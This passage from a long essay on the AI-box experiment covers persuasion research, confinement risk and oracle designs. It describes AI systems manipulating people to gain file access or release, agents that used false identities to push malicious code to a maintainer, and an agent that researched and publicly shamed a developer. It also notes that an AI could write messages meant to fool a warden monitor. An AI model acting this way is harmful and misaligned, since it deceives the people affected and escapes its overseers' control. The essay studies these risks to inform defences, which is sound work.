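- The laboratory's gatekeeper is no better protected than the player was.

The first is plausible for at least some of the games, but the second is doubtful where the players knew each other, as datawitch and Ra did, or where the gatekeeper gave in partly because it was a game.

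The third premise follows almost by definition if "superintelligence" means a mind that outdoes people at everything. It is less certain for the systems that will come first, which could be far better than people at mathematics but only slightly better at manipulation. Even a superintelligent AI would have to infer from the conversation whatever its developers had withheld about their staff.

The fourth premise is the easiest for a laboratory to make false. The game does not let players sleep on an argument or ask other smart people whether they agree with it. A reader of *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* expected to do both with many of a real AI's arguments, after first replying "That sounds plausible".

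Counting the AI player's handicaps and advantages won't show which matter more, but a laboratory has more control over the advantages. The handicaps, chiefly human ability and perhaps two hours to work in, will shrink as AI systems improve. The advantages, chiefly dictated test results and a listener who has to stay, come from the rules of the game, and a laboratory can refuse to grant them to a real AI. A laboratory that lets one overseer talk to an AI alone, accept its account of its own tests and give it wider access on the spot should worry a great deal about the games. A laboratory that does none of these things has less reason to worry about them, but it still has to worry about an AI that can deceive several people and a testing team.

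People can also accept the conclusion without accepting the games as evidence for it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay was ready to bet $2,000 against Yudkowsky's $100 that Yudkowsky couldn't persuade him, but thought a real transhuman AI very probably could. These views are consistent, and they mean that winning the bet would not have reassured him much about a real AI.

Academic writers have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from the games than the games support. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) reports that Yudkowsky persuaded gatekeepers to release him despite a monetary incentive not to, and that others replicated the result. It infers that people shouldn't hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence. That may well be a wise precaution, but the incentive in the two games Yudkowsky had documented on his page was $10 or $20, and the passage leaves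 out his two defeats for larger sums.

*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) goes much further. In its scenario, astronomers receive an AI in a message from space and run it on a computer on the moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. According to the paper, current research indicates that "even well-designed boxes are useless" because a sufficiently intelligent AI will persuade or trick its keepers. It cites Armstrong and colleagues for this, although Armstrong has argued that a confined oracle is strictly safer than a general AI. No research had shown that such boxes are useless. The paper's better argument is that even in a military operation, the staff have feelings and go home after work.

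### Whether a leaky box is worth having

Suppose that the chance of release is small but not zero. People who agree on this still disagree about what follows.

A LessWrong commenter argued that even a 1% chance is catastrophic. Security is only as strong as its weakest link, and if an AI has a 1% chance of talking its guard into switching off the other protections, no amount of clever engineering will make the whole arrangement more than 99% safe. Repetition makes this worse. If each conversation carries an independent chance p of release, the chance of at least one release in n conversations is

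1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that the AI persuades someone in a single conversation, is 1% and the conversations are independent, the risk of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th conversation and reaches 63% at the 100th. Keeping the total risk over 100 conversations below 1% requires a p of about 1 in 10,000. Games could not realistically establish a figure that low, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 refusals in a row. Even showing that p is below 1% would take 299.

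These totals depend heavily on the assumption that the conversations are independent. Suppose instead that one person in a hundred would give in during the first conversation and the other 99 never would. The average risk in a first conversation is still 1%. If one randomly chosen gatekeeper holds all hundred conversations, the total risk is also 1%, but if a hundred different gatekeepers hold one each, it is 63% again. A laboratory that rotates its staff to keep them fresh might therefore make it more likely that the AI reaches someone who will give in. But a gatekeeper who stays in the job for months might wear down, and the games are too short to show how fast.

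The opposing view is that other measures can reduce a small risk further. A prisoner with a 1% chance of escaping might not try if the penalty for failure is death, and developers might design an AI that doesn't take such gambles. The commenter replied that people do attempt desperate escapes, even from North Korean prison camps, when a 1% chance is the best option they have. The response was that developers could make staying put fairly good, so that the AI would have something to lose by trying to escape.

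Shulman, who lost as gatekeeper by opening the box, still favours boxing. He thinks it takes few resources and could help, and he expects it to work better on systems that are only modestly more intelligent than people. In his view the game provides "a bit of evidence" but doesn't show that boxing, broadly understood, is useless. His loss doesn't contradict this view, because a safeguard can fail once and still be useful.

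Much of the dispute depends on whether the gatekeeper's decision disables the other safeguards. If an AI can persuade its gatekeeper one time in ten, and a separate monitor independently stops nine escapes in ten, the AI escapes one time in a hundred. If the gatekeeper can turn off the monitor, the chance rises to one in ten. The weakest-link argument is therefore correct only when the gatekeeper can disable the other safeguards.

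One of datawitch's readers compared the first arrangement to fire safety. Builders put electrical junctions in boxes, divide big buildings into concrete compartments and leave gaps between buildings because they assume careless people will start fires. The reader wanted similar barriers around every computer powerful enough to run an escaped AI, but admitted that the comparison's main weakness is that an escaped AI doesn't glow or smoke. Somebody would therefore have to keep using tools the AI couldn't corrupt to check that each computing cluster was running the software its operators had ordered.

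### A trial that would answer more

Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) observe in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that researchers have acknowledged the threat but not yet studied it systematically, and they call for persuasion evaluations. A proper version of the AI-box game could be one. In 2002 a human had to play the AI, but a trial today could use real language models and compare them with human persuaders.

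Persuasion researchers have already solved many of the practical problems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) registered its designs in advance and randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. It didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person. It also disabled copying and pasting, and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A box trial could use all of these methods. The neutral chat would show how many gatekeepers open the box when nobody is trying to persuade them.

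The payoffs would need the most redesign, because the existing game rewards unconditional refusal. Suppose a referee secretly makes half of the boxed AIs "safe" and half "dangerous", and rewards the persuader for getting out in either case. The gatekeeper starts with $200, gains $20 for releasing a safe AI and loses $180 for releasing a dangerous one. Release is worthwhile only if the AI is more than 90% likely to be safe. The referee also offers the kind of test described earlier, which all safe AIs and one in ten dangerous AIs pass, so a pass is just enough to justify release.

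The game now reveals both kinds of mistake. Opening the box for an AI that has failed the test or never taken it is a mistake, however clever the AI's argument, and a gatekeeper who never opens it gives up a small profit. The organisers could test whether stakes matter by multiplying all the sums by ten for some gatekeepers, or by taking the losses from a charity the gatekeeper cares about.

Other conditions should vary at random as well:

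- Some gatekeepers can sleep on the decision and consult a colleague, while others must decide alone during the session.
- Some receive test results from the referee, and others only from the persuader, as in Yudkowsky's rules.
- Some have one conversation, and others have one a day for several weeks.
- Some know that colleagues will read the log, and others have a promise of privacy.

In a more rigorous series of games, the organisers would register every game before it started and publish every result, including those of abandoned games. They would ask each gatekeeper beforehand how likely they were to release the AI and why they intended to refuse, as Hal Finney suggested in 2002. A week after the game, they would ask whether the gatekeeper still endorsed the decision. Independent readers would check all the logs for bribery and appeals to publicity. The gatekeepers would include security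 staff and AI overseers as well as internet volunteers.

The main obstacle is sample size. If 15 of 300 gatekeepers opened the box, the 95% interval for the release rate would run from about 3% to 8%, which is far more useful than 15% to 95%. A single comparison between two conditions would need about 187 gatekeepers in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%, which means 374 conversations of two hours or more. That is in proportion to existing work. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) calculated that it needed 1,050 participants for a 90% chance of detecting a fairly small effect, though its participants were answering quiz questions, which is less draining than a long game against Tuxedage.

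An ethics committee would also want limits on what the persuader could do. One of datawitch's readers, who had beaten a friend as gatekeeper, would not offer to play strangers, because the rules would let the persuader prepare for weeks and then be as mean as possible for two hours. Some of the most effective tactics seem to have relied on personal weaknesses, so a trial that banned them would probably understate the risk. Participants could consent to more pressure than usual and be free to stop at any time, but the trial would then no longer test a captive listener, and the organisers would have to report how many people left.

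No such trial could include a superintelligence, but one could show whether the release rate rises with more expert persuaders and newer language models under the same conditions. A steady rise would greatly strengthen the inference from human to superhuman persuasion. If the rate levelled off once gatekeepers could consult a colleague and see independent test results, that would be a good reason to require both in any real laboratory, though a system far more capable than those in the trial might still succeed more often.

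## Persuasion by real AI systems and by human impostors

Researchers have now measured how well language models persuade people across thousands of text conversations, with the samples and comparison groups that the role-play games lacked. But most of these experiments ask unsuspecting people for an opinion, whereas a gatekeeper knows that the AI may be hostile, has a strong reason to refuse, and has to decide whether to do something drastic.

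### Competing with expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. In the first, people rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI persuaders moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and the debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

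A gatekeeper starts out opposed to release, so the most relevant listeners are those who initially opposed their statement. Of those who talked to an AI, 48% came to support the statement within a quarter of an hour, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. But some of those who switched had probably opposed the statement only mildly, and the experiment gave them no reason to hold out.

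The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

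This is relevant to Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than his masters. In this experiment, speed seems to have helped the models mainly by letting them say more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and the total number of claims predicted how much they persuaded people better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong.

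A laboratory could therefore make an AI like these less persuasive by limiting how much it writes. The AI would still be about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and a future system might make far better use of 50 words.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The AI had a smaller lead in the share of people who gave anything, beating the canvassers by 6 percentage points. Choosing whether to give is closer to a gatekeeper's choice of whether to release an AI, which is also yes or no. Listeners also had only £1 at stake, while a gatekeeper's decision could affect people's jobs or lives.

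Most of the AI's effect on opinions had worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. It had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision. This fading would not help if a gatekeeper had already given an AI wider access. A compulsory delay before release would help if persuasion fades within days, but the follow-up came too late to show whether it does.

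The researchers point out that the listeners had volunteered for such conversations and that the persuaders were strangers to them. People who would never agree to take part might respond differently.

### Listeners with money at stake

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (later retitled *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz of ten questions with two options each. The most accurate won a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee, so quiz takers had a reason to resist misleading arguments. While they considered each question, a partner argued by chat for one of the options. The partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

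The quiz takers had some warning, since they were told in the instructions that their partner could be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They also had to spend at least two minutes on each question, which resembles the gatekeeper's duty to keep listening.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer to a quiz question, people chose that answer 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when a human argued for it. Many of these answers would have been wrong without any persuasion, because people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Claude's misleading arguments lowered accuracy by about 15 points, from 70.2% for people on their own to 55.1%, while those of human persuaders lowered it by about 8 points.

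Honest advice from the same AI raised accuracy by about 12 points. Averaged over honest and misleading advice, people with an AI partner scored roughly 69%, slightly worse than people with no partner. A quiz taker who ignored the AI would have lost nothing on average, so refusing to be persuaded was a good strategy, as it is in the role-play games.

Knowing that they were talking to a machine evidently didn't protect people from being persuaded. About 91% of those with an AI partner guessed correctly at the end that it was an AI. This is relevant to a confined AI, which can't hide what it is from its gatekeeper.

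Some quiz takers never gave the wrong answer the AI wanted, but each of them faced only about five misleading attempts, too few to show that anyone is immune. If everyone had the same 46% chance of going along with each attempt, about one person in 20 would resist all five by luck.

The AI's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each quiz question. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people may have become familiar with the AI's style. If so, a gatekeeper who talks to an AI for months might become harder to persuade. But the quiz lasted only about half an hour, and the decline could also have come from boredom.

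In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 difficult reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. Some had a helpful AI that was right every time, and others had an unhelpful one that was wrong every time in the early conversations. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the unhelpful AI only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the helpful one. Without that feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

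People can learn whom to trust, but only if someone shows them the correct answers. A gatekeeper can check whether the AI's code runs, but can't find out whether the AI is safe to release until after releasing it. A dangerous AI could build a good record by writing code that works, then lie about being safe to release.

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI that had been right in four conversations argued for a false answer in the fifth, and it persuaded people at a rate well above chance. Only 24 participants were in that position, all undergraduates answering questions they had felt unsure about. The AI's good record may not have added much trust, since participants tended to rely on the AI from the start and to stop only when they saw it make mistakes. That is arguably worse for a laboratory, because a boxed AI might not have to earn its gatekeeper's trust.

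### When the AI asks for access

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the question of wider access than research on wrong quiz answers, because it included a request for access. Each of its 120 participants discussed four decisions with an AI, which had a hidden goal in two of them. In one scenario, the participant was creating a website with a coding assistant. When it had a hidden goal, the assistant tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory, where personal files are usually kept, although the job didn't require this. The other scenarios involved choosing a job candidate, an investment fund and a business strategy.

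Across the four scenarios, the AI with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4% of the time. For some participants, the researchers added a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and privately warned the participant when it suspected manipulation. The warden couldn't block messages or overrule the participant, but the success rate with it was only 30.4%. For the file request, the rate fell by 39 percentage points, so at least 39% of participants without a warden had agreed to it.

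This is probably the best evidence so far that a language model can talk ordinary people into giving it more access than it needs. It is weaker evidence about gatekeepers, for several reasons:

- The researchers deliberately made half of each participant's conversations harmless, so that people wouldn't assume the AI was manipulating them. A gatekeeper would start with that assumption.
- The website was part of a role-played scenario, so participants presumably weren't exposing their own files.
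- The assistant asked for access through a series of small yes-or-no questions. Someone who doesn't know what a home directory contains may have agreed without understanding how much they were giving away. In the terms used earlier, that is closer to a trick than to a knowing grant.

The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, a fast model that the researchers chose partly so that participants wouldn't lose interest while waiting for replies. In half of its attempts, it received the participant's personality scores and answers about their experience with programming and investing. This made almost no difference to the outcome of the file request, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The result is mildly surprising because players in the role-play games who knew their gatekeeper's weaknesses seem to have used them very effectively. However, an AI learns much less from five personality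 scores than a person learns from living with someone.

The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the one it was watching. This is encouraging for a laboratory, which might not have a trustworthy AI as capable as the one in the box. But the adversary never talked to the warden directly, and an AI that knew about the warden could write messages meant to fool both the warden and the human.

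However, when the AI had no hidden goal, a warden reduced the rate of good decisions by 8.6 percentage points. In the file scenario, this was less harmful than it sounds. People whom the warden had made suspicious of a reasonable request usually didn't refuse outright. They offered something narrower, such as uploading the particular files the assistant needed, which is often what a sensible gatekeeper would do.

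Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models played the listeners. In one of the 14 scenarios, which is almost exactly the AI-box problem, an AI in a sealed test environment tries to persuade its safety operator to give it unrestricted internet access. Across all 14 scenarios, the adversaries succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. The success rate in the containment scenario could be far from these averages, because rates ranged from below 10% to above 90% depending on the scenario and the models. The simulated listeners were also poor substitutes for people, and the researchers recommend using the simulation to compare wardens, not to estimate how easily people are persuaded.

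In the simulations, the adversary's success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden explained its suspicions than when it sent only a fixed notice that there was some risk. If people react the same way, telling a gatekeeper once that the AI may be manipulative will help less than pointing out the manipulation as it happens.

Some permission experiments don't involve persuasion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. All groups read the same descriptions of the actions and differed only in which actions ran automatically, needed approval or were blocked. The experiment can therefore show which permission system catches an assistant that does too much, but not whether the assistant could argue its way past the system.

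The table compares the experiments with the gatekeeper's position.

| Experiment | What listeners knew | Their reason to resist | What the persuader wanted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, policy issues | Not whether the partner was an AI | Their existing opinion | A change of opinion | AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters |
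| The same paper, donations | Not whether the partner was an AI | Keeping up to £1 | A gift to charity | AI raised about 15 pence more per person than canvassers |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | The partner might be an AI and might not help | A possible £10 bonus | A wrong answer | 45.7% compliance with AI, 35.4% with humans |
| Jones and colleagues | The study involved some deception | Wanting to be right | A changed answer | An unhelpful AI persuaded 48% without feedback, 21% with it |
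| Wachowiak and colleagues | The partner was an AI | Doing a role-played task well | A poor decision, or access to files | 65.4% success, 30.4% with a warden |

None of these listeners believed that a mistake could be catastrophic. The experiments convincingly show that current models are good at changing the minds of people who have little to lose. It is still unknown how much resolving firmly in advance to refuse would protect someone.

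### People who acted for an AI

Real cases can involve much higher stakes, but they may not be representative. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine was testing LaMDA, an unreleased language model, for discriminatory or hateful speech. He became convinced that it was sentient. In June he told the *Washington Post* about his belief and published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. He also said that LaMDA had asked him for a lawyer and that he had invited one to his home to talk to it. Google rejected his claims, put him on leave for breaching confidentiality, and dismissed him in July.

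Lemoine risked his career for a model far less capable than today's, which no participant in these experiments had to do. But he is one of many people who talked to LaMDA, and there is no good evidence that the model was pursuing a plan. His own religious and moral views seem to have mattered a great deal. He also had no power to release LaMDA, so the company could refuse.

A much larger group of people took an AI's side in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some spoke as if they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

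Users who were attached to GPT-4o couldn't restore it themselves, so they put pressure on the people who could. There is no public sign that the model tried to bring this about, so the case is a poor example of persuasion, though it is a useful warning about attachment. A laboratory that worries only about what its AI says to one gatekeeper could overlook the customers, and perhaps the employees, who have grown fond of it.

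### Agents that put pressure on software maintainers

In July 2026, an AI agent used deception to try to get access from a real person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the case in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had given agents a difficult cybersecurity exercise with an open internet connection. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Most of these came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

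In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. The project's maintainer decides which changes to accept, so the agent created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused.

A student, Sinan Can Demir, had helped by warning the maintainer that the code was malicious. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent then argued with Demir in public, claimed the harmful part was an accidental leftover from testing, and used a second false identity to vouch for the first. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion. He resolved his doubt by running the code in an isolated environment and examining it again, with some help from Claude.

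Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters (2026) that this had gone from "autonomous hacking to interactive deception", which seems fair. It is also one of the few cases in which an AI's persuasion failed for a reason that outsiders can see. Demir won the argument because he could check the code by a method the agent couldn't influence, not because he was stubborn or clever.

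Unlike the AI in the AI box, this agent already had internet access, pretended to be human, and tried to get the maintainer to accept something harmful without realising it. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and a mistake in some of the instructions had led agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed it was acting in the real world. The incident shows that a current model can attempt this kind of deception without being told to, but it doesn't show how often models would try or how often they would succeed.

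An agent that didn't hide being an AI had pressured a different maintainer in February 2026. It submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reports that tests suggested the change would make part of the program about 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change anyway because the project reserved certain beginner-level tasks for humans.

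The agent responded with an article attacking Shambaugh, which accused him of prejudice and suggested that he felt threatened by AI. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and used it in its argument.

Shambaugh was closer to a gatekeeper than the maintainer in the AISI case was, because he knew he was dealing with a machine. The agent had a decent argument, at least about speed, but the project's rule concerned who could submit the change, so the quality of the code didn't matter. A gatekeeper who has agreed in advance that only independent tests can justify release is in a similar position. However, Shambaugh only had to refuse a faster chart, which is easier than refusing an AI that offers a cure for cancer.

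A boxed AI couldn't publish an article about its gatekeeper. It would need someone outside to do it, as Lemoine did for LaMDA.

### Impostors at the help desk

People have been talking their way into computer systems for much longer than AI has. In September 2023, hackers disrupted MGM Resorts' hotels and casinos. They reportedly got in by phoning the company's IT help desk and pretending to be an employee. MGM estimated the damage at about $100 million.

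Marks and Spencer, a British retailer, suffered a similar attack in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had impersonated someone and that a third party was involved. Press reports again suggested that the attackers got in through a help desk. The company expected to lose about £300 million in profit.

These attacks show that a stranger can get extensive access just by talking to people whose job includes checking identities. Their success rate is unknown, because companies rarely announce the calls their staff refused. An attacker can also phone many companies and needs only one to make a mistake.

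The bigger difference is in what the listener believes. A help-desk worker who resets a password for an impostor thinks the caller is a colleague entitled to use the account. Resetting passwords is the worker's job, so the impostor only has to pass as that colleague, without overcoming any resolve to refuse. A gatekeeper knows that an AI is writing and that it has no right to leave, so the AI has to change the gatekeeper's mind about what to do.

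The help-desk cases are therefore poor evidence that an AI could persuade a gatekeeper who knows it is confined, but better evidence about an AI that can also reach other people. An AI that could send one email to the laboratory's help desk under an engineer's name would be in the same position as the MGM hackers. The usual defence also works the same way against both. Before granting anything, the help-desk worker calls the real employee on a number already on file.

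## Oracle designs that limit what an AI can say or gain

Some oracle designs aim to protect people even if they are bad at resisting persuasion. They give the AI too little room to write anything persuasive, or they arrange its rewards so that it gains nothing by persuading people. A help-desk worker gets similar protection by calling back the employee a caller claims to be, because the decision then no longer depends on what the caller says.

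In any such design, an answer has to reach people to be useful, and anything that reaches people can influence them. Even if developers ran an AI in a simulated world, told it nothing about themselves and only watched, they would still be receiving information from it, and an AI that guessed it was being watched could choose its behaviour to influence them. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed ways of controlling an oracle and found that even this limited kind of AI presents "considerable challenges".

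The philosopher David Chalmers had described confining an AI as a problem of "leakproofing". Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, tried to formalise the problem and proposed a confinement protocol, claiming only that it "might delay" harm from AI while people enjoyed some of the benefits. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he still thought secure long-term confinement unlikely and hoped mainly to buy time. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wrote guidelines for software that confines an AI under study. They wanted the software to withstand leaks, cyberattacks and social engineering, meaning manipulation of the people in charge.

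### Measuring how much the AI can say

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among n such options carries log₂ n bits. A choice among 1,000 carries just under 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024.

A conversation carries far more. Tuxedage and SoundLogic exchanged about 12,000 words in roughly two hours. Suppose that the AI player wrote half of them and that a word takes six characters, including the space. English is predictable enough that each character adds only about one bit, on a common rough estimate. The AI's side of the conversation then carried

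6,000 words × 6 characters × 1 bit = 36,000 bits,

or about 3,600 times as much as one choice from the list. These inputs are rough, but doubling or halving any one of them wouldn't change the comparison much.

| What the AI may send | Bits | Number of possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| One of 32 options | 5 | 32 |
| One of 1,000 options | About 10 | 1,000 |
| 54 words of English | About 320 | About 10^98 |
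| 294 words of English | About 1,800 | About 10^531 |
| One side of a two-hour chat | About 36,000 | About 10^10,837 |

In the persuasion experiments, the AI's messages were typically 294 words long and the human debaters' were 54. The AI still matched the debaters when held to roughly their length and speed, so cutting a channel to a few hundred bits per message isn't enough. If the AI must choose from only 1,000 possible answers, people can read them all beforehand and remove any that look dangerous. Even a short paragraph could be written in too many ways for people to check them all.

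The number of bits in an answer measures how much the AI can choose, not how much harm it can do. If a general asks whether enemy missiles are on their way, a false "yes" is only one bit but could start a war. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) cites Bostrom's argument that even a minimal channel can't fully guarantee safety.

The safest questions are those where a wrong answer does little harm. Suppose that one of two cancer treatments works, nobody knows which, and each trial takes three years. The researchers intend to try both if necessary, so they ask the oracle which to try first. Choosing by coin toss would cause 1.5 years of unnecessary delay on average, and a hostile oracle could raise this to three. That would be a serious loss, but the oracle couldn't make them do anything they weren't already willing to do.

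### Choosing from a fixed list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a deliberately pessimistic model in which at least one of the oracle's possible outputs, called e, would eventually lead to its release, and release earns it the highest possible reward. Any oracle clever enough to find e will send it. The paper mentions the AI players' surprisingly high success rate in the role-play games, but its designs don't depend on that result because the model already assumes that people will give in.

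Their low-bandwidth oracle is safe only if e is missing from the list of permitted answers. It works like this:

1. People draw up a list of answers, leaving out any that might lead to the oracle's release.
2. The oracle picks one, and people read it and act on it.
3. When the outcome becomes clear, they reward the oracle for how good its answer was, and the episode ends.

For example, people might give the oracle a list of companies and want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. If the list has N companies and the oracle's choice comes r-th, the reward is

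R = (N − r) / (N − 1).

With 1,000 companies, the best choice earns 1, the worst earns 0, and the 500th earns about 0.5.

The oracle must maximize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could send a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. At 10 bits a question, the oracle would need about 3,600 questions to send as much information as the AI's side of the two-hour chat, or roughly a year at ten questions a day.

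Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest a more general version, in which people estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. It's hard to see how anyone could make that estimate, because most of the winning conversations in the role-play games are secret and a better persuader might need fewer words. Checking what each permitted answer means seems much more reliable than limiting its length, though it restricts the oracle to answers people have thought of.

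An oracle can sometimes make its answer come true. Suppose people ask which of 20 banks will fail first and then publish the answer. Depositors might rush to withdraw their money from whichever bank the oracle names. The oracle would then be rewarded for a correct prediction, even though it had chosen which bank failed. It could do this with an answer of less than five bits, which is enough to pick one bank out of 20.

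The best questions for a fixed list are therefore those whose answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a slightly larger class of "top answer preserving" questions, where the answer that would earn the most when the oracle stays silent also earns the most when it speaks. For instance, a prediction about shares can push up the price of the company it names, as long as that company would have come first anyway.

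People can also have the oracle choose from a list when they can't recognise the right answer directly. To decide which research project to fund, for example, they can fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its project did. They don't have to define "better" beforehand. But this doubles the number of projects they must fund, and the reward may take years to arrive.

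### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, doesn't need a short list. It allows the oracle to write e, but makes doing so worthless to it. The procedure is as follows:

1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit in three months.
2. The oracle records its answer, and a random device decides whether to hide it permanently. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure and specify only a small probability, so take 1 in 100 as an example.
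3. In the other 99 cases out of 100, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
4. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was.

Let F be the true figure and o the oracle's answer. A suitable score is −(F − o)², so the oracle loses more the further off it is. Its expected reward is

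−0.01 × [Var(F) + (E(F) − o)²],

where E(F) and Var(F) are the mean and variance of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. The oracle can't affect either of them in that world, so it does best by giving the mean. If the profit would be 4 or 10 with equal probability, an answer of 7 has an expected reward of −0.09, and an answer of 10 has −0.18. A message that persuades its readers to release the oracle earns nothing extra, because the oracle gets zero whenever it has readers.

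With this score, an erasure can only leave the oracle worse off, so it would prefer not to have one. Adding a constant to make all the scores positive would make it prefer an erasure. The design therefore works only if the oracle can't influence the random device. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that it also needs a scoring system the oracle can't manipulate.

They tested the idea by training a very simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was erased before anyone read it, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people read a prediction, it was partly self-fulfilling, and the company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with an original profit of 6 and a predicted profit of 6 therefore made 7.8. The network learned from the erased episodes, and its error in those fell to zero. Its error in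 the other episodes remained substantial, because it was predicting what would have happened if nobody had read its answer.

An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people do read its answers could instead get a perfect score for the same company by predicting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The prediction would make itself true by raising the profit from 7.8 to 10.5. The reward for accuracy is enough to produce this result, even if the oracle has no wish to manipulate anyone.

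The counterfactual oracle's published forecasts will often be wrong for the same reason. This is an advantage when people want a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to act on the prediction and make it false. The forecasts are much less helpful when people want to know what will happen after they follow the oracle's advice, since the oracle predicts a world in which they never received it.

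*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the oracle's incentives with a diagram of two copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the other. The answer's effect on readers can't change the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence them.

If answers are erased in 1 in 100 episodes, collecting 1,000 scored episodes takes about 100,000 episodes. To help with this, Armstrong and O'Rourke let people ask many questions in one episode and add up the scores. People also have to carry on as normal after an erasure. If they asked whether a medical treatment would work, they still have to test it, or the automatic system will have no result to score the answer against. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses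 for planning. This would avoid the lost answers, but the oracle's answers would presumably be only as good as its picture of that world.

### An agent that gains nothing outside the room

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs need a question whose outcome people can score. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, wanted a boxed AI that could do any task a person can judge, such as constructing a good argument. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is "myopic" because it tries to maximize only its reward in the current episode.

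BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI receives zero for every remaining step. In a ten-step episode, BoMAI can earn at most 4 if the operator leaves after four steps, but up to 10 if the operator stays to the end. BoMAI therefore has a reason to keep the door shut, unlike the AI in the role-play games.

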